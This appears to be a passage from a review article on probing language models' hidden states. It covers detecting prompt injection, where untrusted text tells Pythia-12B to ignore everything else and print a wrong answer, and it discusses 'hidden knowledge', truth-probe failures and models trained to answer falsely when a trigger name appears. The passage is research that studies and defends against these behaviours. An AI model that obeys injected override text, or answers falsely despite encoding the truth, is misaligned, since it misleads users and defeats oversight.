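Belrose and colleagues used a similar detector on *prompt injection*, in which untrusted text includes a command to disregard the model's instructions. They gave Pythia-12B few-shot prompts for nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 49.1% on SST-2 film reviews and to zero on three other tasks.

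For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave every possible answer at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to these sequences from normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors could tell attacked prompts from normal ones. As a simple baseline, they measured how far a single hidden state from the middle layer lay from those of normal prompts. The table gives AUROC values, using the better of the two detectors in each case.

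| Task | Tuned-lens predictions | Single-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and four other tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| MC-TACO (questions about time) | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The injected message clearly changes how predictions develop over the layers. But the baseline does as well or better on eight of the nine tasks without using the answers. Every attacked prompt also contained nearly the same extra sentence, which could make the hidden states unusual regardless of what happened to the right answer. The detector shows only that the predictions developed unusually. Researchers would have to measure the accuracy of each layer, as Halawi and colleagues did with false demonstrations, to find out whether the model had the right answer before the attack took effect.

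### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Models also give wrong answers to ordinary questions, with no trained-in quirk or hostile text. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They tested four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. The probes worked best at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC for the instruction-tuned Mistral model was 0.85, against 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

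They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This choice would make little difference if the model already gave the answers that its internal states marked as correct. Accuracy changed little on questions that Mistral mostly got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model usually repeated one wrong answer, split its answers between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still generate a wrong one.

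Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They measure knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$, which gives each candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$ a number. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$. The model's knowledge of the fact is then the share of pairs in the right order:

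$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method may also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than a margin that allows for chance variation.

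One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. A BMW engine has the same code. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and ranking the candidates by probability put only three of the eight pairs in the right order. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", five pairs were in the right order. A probe ordered all eight correctly, even though "Volvo Buses" did not occur once in 1,000 sampled answers.

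The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat all three external methods for every model and every type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best external method's, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no paraphrase of the answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%.

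The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but the study tested only three. A better way of questioning the model might shrink the gap between the probe and these methods. In Llama, asking whether an answer was true already removed much of it. The practical gain is also small so far. Accuracy rose from 21.2% when the models answered in the usual way to 23.7% when the probe chose among the samples. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

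Another reason for caution about the answers that never appeared is that the probe reads the hidden state the model forms after the researchers have supplied a candidate answer. A high score for "Volvo Buses" shows that the model's states favour it once it is in the text, but not that any layer contained it while the model was generating its own answer. Models, like people, can recognise an answer more easily than they can retrieve it, and only retrieval would support the claim that an answer was present in the layers and then lost.

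Similar gaps occur with numerical facts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on language models' hidden states often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models did in their written answers. The linear models needed only a few dozen labelled examples, and their advantage was greatest for less common statistics.

### Probes that fail on new statements

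A probe that finds what a model takes to be true should keep working when the wording or the subject changes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes to separate true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found these probes failed on negated versions of the same statements.

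Poulis and colleagues traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

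Harder tasks caused failures that no choice of layer fixed. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. Probes also failed to transfer between sums with one operation and sums with two or three.

Models may represent correctness differently for each kind of question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from incorrect to correct answers separately for science questions, biology exams and common misconceptions. In two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, these directions were almost at right angles. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between most other pairs of datasets, the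 probes rarely did better than the output probabilities alone.

Defenders of truth probes have several replies, some summarised by Poulis and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues found that truth occupies two directions, one that reverses when a statement contains "not" and one that doesn't, so a probe can avoid the reversal by using the second. Poulis and colleagues object that the balance between these directions is specific to the layer Bürger's team examined. The reversing direction dominates in earlier layers and the stable one in later layers. Liu and colleagues improved transfer by training a probe on more than 40 datasets instead of one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, and that simple probes can find them there.

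These replies explain part of the problem. Several of the early failures came from training a probe on one kind of statement, or from reading a layer where the model had not yet processed the word "not". The replies don't explain the failures on counting and longer sums, which Poulis and colleagues found in models of up to nine billion parameters. Neither side has settled whether much larger models differ.

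### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, which is often not the same as whether it is right. A model with no information about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago", a city that often appears alongside his name, instead of Honolulu. The second error draws on a learned association, as a correct answer would.

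To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the person or thing the question was about and measured how much its output changed. They classed an error as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, with 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

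| Basis for the prediction | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A detector tested on a mixture of errors can therefore score well mainly by detecting guesses. Monthly Wikipedia page views, shown in the popularity row, identify unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, even though they contain no information about the model's states. Training the models to decline questions had the same limitation. LLaMA learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

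Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how they defined associated errors, but they report the same similarity under other interventions that played no part in the definition. Their probe scored 0.69 on LLaMA, well above the 0.49 for output probability, so the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond the model's confidence, though not enough to rely on. Their results and those of Gekhman and colleagues can both be true, because Cheang and colleagues' probes compared answers to different questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

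### From "decodable" to "the model knows"

A probe may predict which of a model's answers are correct by detecting something simpler than knowledge, such as the topic of the question. If a model correctly answers 90% of questions about capitals and 20% of questions about minor novelists, a probe that recognised only the topic would predict its accuracy quite well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with baselines built from such features of the prompt. The hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. This is expected, the paper argues, because a model's states must encode its decision whether to refuse a question, but correctness depends on how the output relates to the world, which the model need not represent.

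The model's output is another baseline that a probe should beat. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the baseline was already close to perfect. Gekhman and colleagues' design removes the influence of the topic, because every candidate answers the same question. They also tested their probe on facts not seen in training. Control tasks like those of Hewitt and Liang address the remaining worry that a probe has memorised its training data.

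A probe should also be tested on new cases where truth no longer coincides with whatever accompanied it in training, as when Alice is changed to Bob. Success on new questions about spouses and record labels would support only the narrower claim that the states distinguish right from wrong answers about such facts, not that the model has a general representation of truth that its answers don't reflect.

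Even a well-controlled probe that transfers may read information that the model never uses. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* leaves this question open for its own probes, although it cites earlier work by Marks and Tegmark in which changing a similar direction strongly affected the output. Mallen and colleagues found some evidence that quirky models use the information that a probe reads. The direction from the average state for false statements to the average state for true ones recovered 69% of the gap in the hard transfer test, and it influenced the models' outputs far more than the directions found by logistic regression.

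A test of whether the model uses a truth direction also has to account for why the model answers wrongly. Training has taught the model to answer by another rule when Bob is in the prompt, so changing the truth direction might leave its answer unchanged even if it represents the truth. A more informative test would change the direction in Alice's prompts to check that the answers change accordingly, then check that the same direction still separates true from false in Bob's. If both checks succeed, the information that produces correct answers for Alice is still present when the model answers falsely for Bob. In that sense, it is reasonable to say that the model knows the answer it doesn't give.
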